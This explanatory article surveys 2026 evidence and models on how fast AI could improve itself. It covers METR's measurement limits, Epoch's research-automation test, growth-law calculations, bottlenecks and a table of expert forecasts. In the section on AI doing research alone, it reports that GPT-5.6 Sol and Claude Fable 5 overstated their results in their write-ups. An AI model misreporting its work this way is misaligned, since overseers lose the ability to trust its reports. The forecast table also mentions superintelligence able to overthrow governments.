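By November 2026 METR was less sure of its measurement methods. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covered public models and gave equal weight in its title to the growing difficulty of measuring them. Part of the difficulty is that once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can't distinguish it from a better model, and Anthropic's tests are increasingly close to that point. Harder tasks are slow and expensive to calibrate. Learning that a task takes an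 expert two weeks means paying an expert for two weeks, and probably several, since people differ. With only a few tasks at the top of the range, one success or failure can change a model's estimate substantially.

The newer capability indexes, METR's MCI and Epoch's ECI, also show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's pretraining loss, so the sevenfold figure still has no counterpart in tests of what AI can do. On 5 December METR suggested that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers, so a model can get better at prediction without getting equally better at using long outputs.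 METR called this a hypothesis, in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

### When AI does the research alone

Two experiments in 2026 directly tested how well AI can do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-invented one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They had prior knowledge of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

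The comparison was harsh, because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and people presumably tried many that didn't. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short. Still, two strong models came nowhere near the kind of success that a takeoff driven by AI research needs.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The pattern matches what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

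Research can still speed up a great deal even if AI contributes no ideas. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, eight for writing code and running experiments and two for choosing the idea and judging the results. If AI cuts the eight days to one, the project takes three days and the researcher works more than three times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the other two days would limit the researcher to working five times as fast.

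That limit matters because doubling overall progress probably requires speeding up the people involved by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through more training compute and through better algorithms, which achieve more with each unit of compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the pace with the same compute requires nine times the labor, because the pace rises with the square root of labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times the labor. She then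 raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

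A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the failures of AI working alone. In the ten-day example, everything that AI can't accelerate would have to fit into one day. It might, if a good researcher needs very little time to choose what to try, or if AI allows so many cheap experiments that poor choices hardly matter. Otherwise, the true acceleration at Anthropic is probably closer to 1.4 than 2, or AI's share of it is smaller than 80%.

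### The economy

None of this has yet had a dramatic effect on economic growth. Christiano's slow takeoff requires world growth averaging about 19% a year for four years. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). At that rate, output would double in about 16 years. The world economy has recently grown more slowly, at around 3% a year.

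Even the American figure partly reflects spending on AI rather than what AI produces, because building a data center adds to output whether or not its models prove useful.

Economic output could lag well behind AI's abilities for several years. Developers use their strongest models internally before they sell them, and AI research is such a small part of the economy that a tenfold increase in its speed would barely affect total output at first. Customers then have to reorganize their work, and Altman admitted he had expected that to happen faster. Some work can't go much faster however good the AI is. For example, clinical trials could still take years even if a company designed the drug in an afternoon.

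On Christiano's definition, growth could look ordinary until shortly before a fast takeoff began, so ordinary growth is poor evidence against one. Several years of growth near 19% would suggest that a slow takeoff was under way, and no large economy is growing at close to that rate.

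## What models and forecasts say about how fast a takeoff could be

All of these measurements come from a period in which people still direct AI research. To estimate what would happen if AI took over that work, researchers build mathematical models of whether each improvement would make the next one come sooner or later. These models quantify the balance Bostrom described between AI's growing ability to do research and the rising difficulty of further improvements.

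### The growth law

Most of the models start from a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it reads:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

A measures how good the software is, for instance how much useful work it gets from a given chip. E is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ gives the returns to effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers improve the software only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays constant, the software's growth rate halves each time the software gets twice as good.

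While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows how many months a sixteenfold gain (four doublings) would take if the first doubling took six months. The values of λ − β are illustrative.

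| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | about 15 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| −0.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 12 | 17 | about 43 |

The gap widens quickly after that. Eight doublings would take about 19 months in the first case and 18 years in the last.

### What past progress suggests

Researchers estimate the exponents λ and β from historical data and usually report their ratio, r = λ/β, which is above 1 if progress speeds up and below 1 if it slows down. When software and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If software doubled four times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 2.

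In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast the effort behind it was growing. They found that the software was probably improving faster. If so, the first AI able to fully automate its own development might create dramatically better systems within months, using the same chips.

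*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, calculates how quickly progress might accelerate. It uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research, and assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, software improves ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

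They also estimated the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

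The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas economists usually assume λ is at most 1. If λ were 0.7 and β about 0.5, r would be the same but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Either result would fit Altman's "small number of years". But r is also uncertain, and for two of the three fields the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

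A second Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent rate, which includes gains from both chips and software, although only software improves in the model.

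In a forum version of the paper, the researchers called the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and had little confidence in its specific numbers. One of them acknowledged in the comments on the LessWrong version that the estimates of the limits of software improvement were especially speculative. A wider range for those estimates would make the most dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

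### Why progress can't go vertical

Taken literally, the numbers that Chan and colleagues used imply infinitely good software after about 19 months, because each doubling takes less time than the last and the doubling times add up to a finite total. Chan and colleagues don't expect this, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the problem to the law's assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, AI improves in rounds. A developer designs a model, trains it and uses it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. For progress to go vertical, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. He thinks this is very unlikely. Large training runs can now take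 three months or more. Better software could shorten them, but only down to some minimum.

A takeoff could be fast without the growth curve becoming vertical, however. Each round could still bring a bigger gain than the last. Ord finds it plausible that growth would climb to a much higher rate as AI shortened the rounds, hold steady for a while, and then slow as the software approached some limit. Few governments could adapt to even a constant tenfold speed-up, which Ord points out would bring a decade of progress every year.

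Ord also thinks that measurements will not show in advance whether progress will eventually go vertical. That depends on how the whole process continues, so a year or two of accelerating data can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### Compute for experiments

The models above include chips only as hardware for running AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten experiments at the scale of its best model. New software then halves the compute each experiment needs, but the company uses the same software to build a model that would once have taken twice as much compute. An experiment at the new scale uses as much compute as before, so the company can still run only ten, however many AI researchers it has.

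Chan and colleagues accept that there would be no software-driven explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they would have to. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs to much larger ones, and a huge AI workforce might get better at it. Eth and Davidson also thought there were possible ways around compute-heavy experiments and slow retraining. But small experiments may reveal little about what works in frontier models.

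The historical record is a poor guide to takeoff speed because companies were rapidly adding compute throughout the period it covers. Some of the progress credited to better ideas may have needed more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else.

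The smaller figure is probably too low for a company that already has enormous data centers, because the company could still discover new methods that work best at large scale. But with a fixed number of chips, it would no longer get the gains that came from moving to a larger scale, so the true r for a software-only takeoff is probably lower than the historical estimates. This is the most serious gap in the case for acceleration, and only AI companies have the data to fill it.

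### Tasks that resist automation

Jones, whose growth law underlies the case for an explosion, doubts that the economy will accelerate quickly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a chain of tasks that can't easily replace one another. In a simple version with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making one task a thousand times more productive only doubles total output, because the slower task, or weak link, holds back the rest.

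Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to decades of US data and ran it forward. If AI continues historical patterns, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both simulations because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but in neither does this happen within a few years.

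*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, objects mainly to the assumed pace of automation. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti considered. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Automation has spread slowly so far, as Jones and Tonetti argue, but that history can't show what will happen when machines can learn most new tasks themselves.

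Their dates also concern economic growth, which could lag well behind AI's abilities. AI companies may automate their own research early, because the work is mostly digital and an AI can often check quickly whether a change helped. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may speed up the risks even as they slow the benefits, because breaking one link can do enormous damage. For example, someone could use an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system.

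### More researchers or better ones

AI research has weak links of its own, such as judging which ideas are worth trying. The basic growth law leaves them out by assuming that enough mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on those tasks.

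An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. The company's AI workforce also stops growing if only capability improves, because the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

Tadepalli used recent data to estimate a return, comparable to r, for both efficiency and capability. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. Capability is harder to measure, so he used METR's record of the length of tasks AI can complete and the mix of task lengths in METR's tests. By his estimate, each doubling of the length AI can complete automates about 60% of the work still left to people. His estimated return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

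Both estimates are rough. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and an explosion followed in 49% of the draws. He warns that the data are too weak and too old for this figure to be read as the probability of an explosion. More usefully, efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

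Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of more than ten. The return would rise to about 1.4 with only the highest figure Tadepalli pooled, and fall to about 0.1 with only the lowest.

The model assumes that experiments need no compute, which makes an explosion too easy. It also assumes that AI never fully automates research, and it counts AI with better judgment than any human researcher only as more efficient, which may make an explosion too hard. The capability estimate also relies on METR's task lengths, and Ord warns that even an infinite task length would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test. An AI could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

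### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled prompted many new forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its view the most. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that its forecasters' timelines had barely moved. Even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November.

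Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred a factor of 1.7 from METR's report, so in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* they tried several new ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's figure, gave a median of February 2027, partly because it lets automation speed up further automation. The model gave later dates when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

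Cotra extended her estimate for Anthropic into the future. She called the result a naive extrapolation, and it depends on the acceleration continuing to compound.

In 2018, Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He gave his new view in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing was. Until a few months before the interview, Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026).

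Two others were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people were overreacting. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, who debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), expects full automation to take much longer.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
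|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
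| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Patel | Explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | Explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's and Christiano's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

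Most of these forecasts give dates for milestones, so they indicate takeoff speed only through the gap between one milestone and the next. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman researcher in 2027 and gives roughly even odds that AI will beat experts at nearly everything by the end of that year. It therefore thinks a gap of less than a year is quite likely. Christiano's one-in-three scenario might also count as a fast takeoff under his 2018 definition. If superintelligence arrived within a year and soon afterward doubled world output in a single year, there would have been no four-year doubling first.

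Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that chances of 20% and 50% were not hugely different and that either called for serious planning. Erdil's median of 2040 is compatible with a 20% chance of an explosion within about two years, so it does not rule out a fast takeoff.

The forecasts share sources, so they don't independently confirm one another. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest source, Cotra's essay is about it, and Patel cites it as evidence. Mowshowitz complained that people had needed METR to tell them what the companies were already saying. The forecasters also draw on each other's work. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and one of the AI Futures Project's methods was a toy model by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote both Forethought papers and the paper by Chan and colleagues. If METR overestimated AI's share of the speed-up, several of these dates would have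 to move later.

Recent experience gives some reason to take short timelines seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most experts, including himself, had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. But people still did most of the thinking in AI research during that period, so we can infer little from the forecasts' accuracy about how quickly AI would improve without human researchers.
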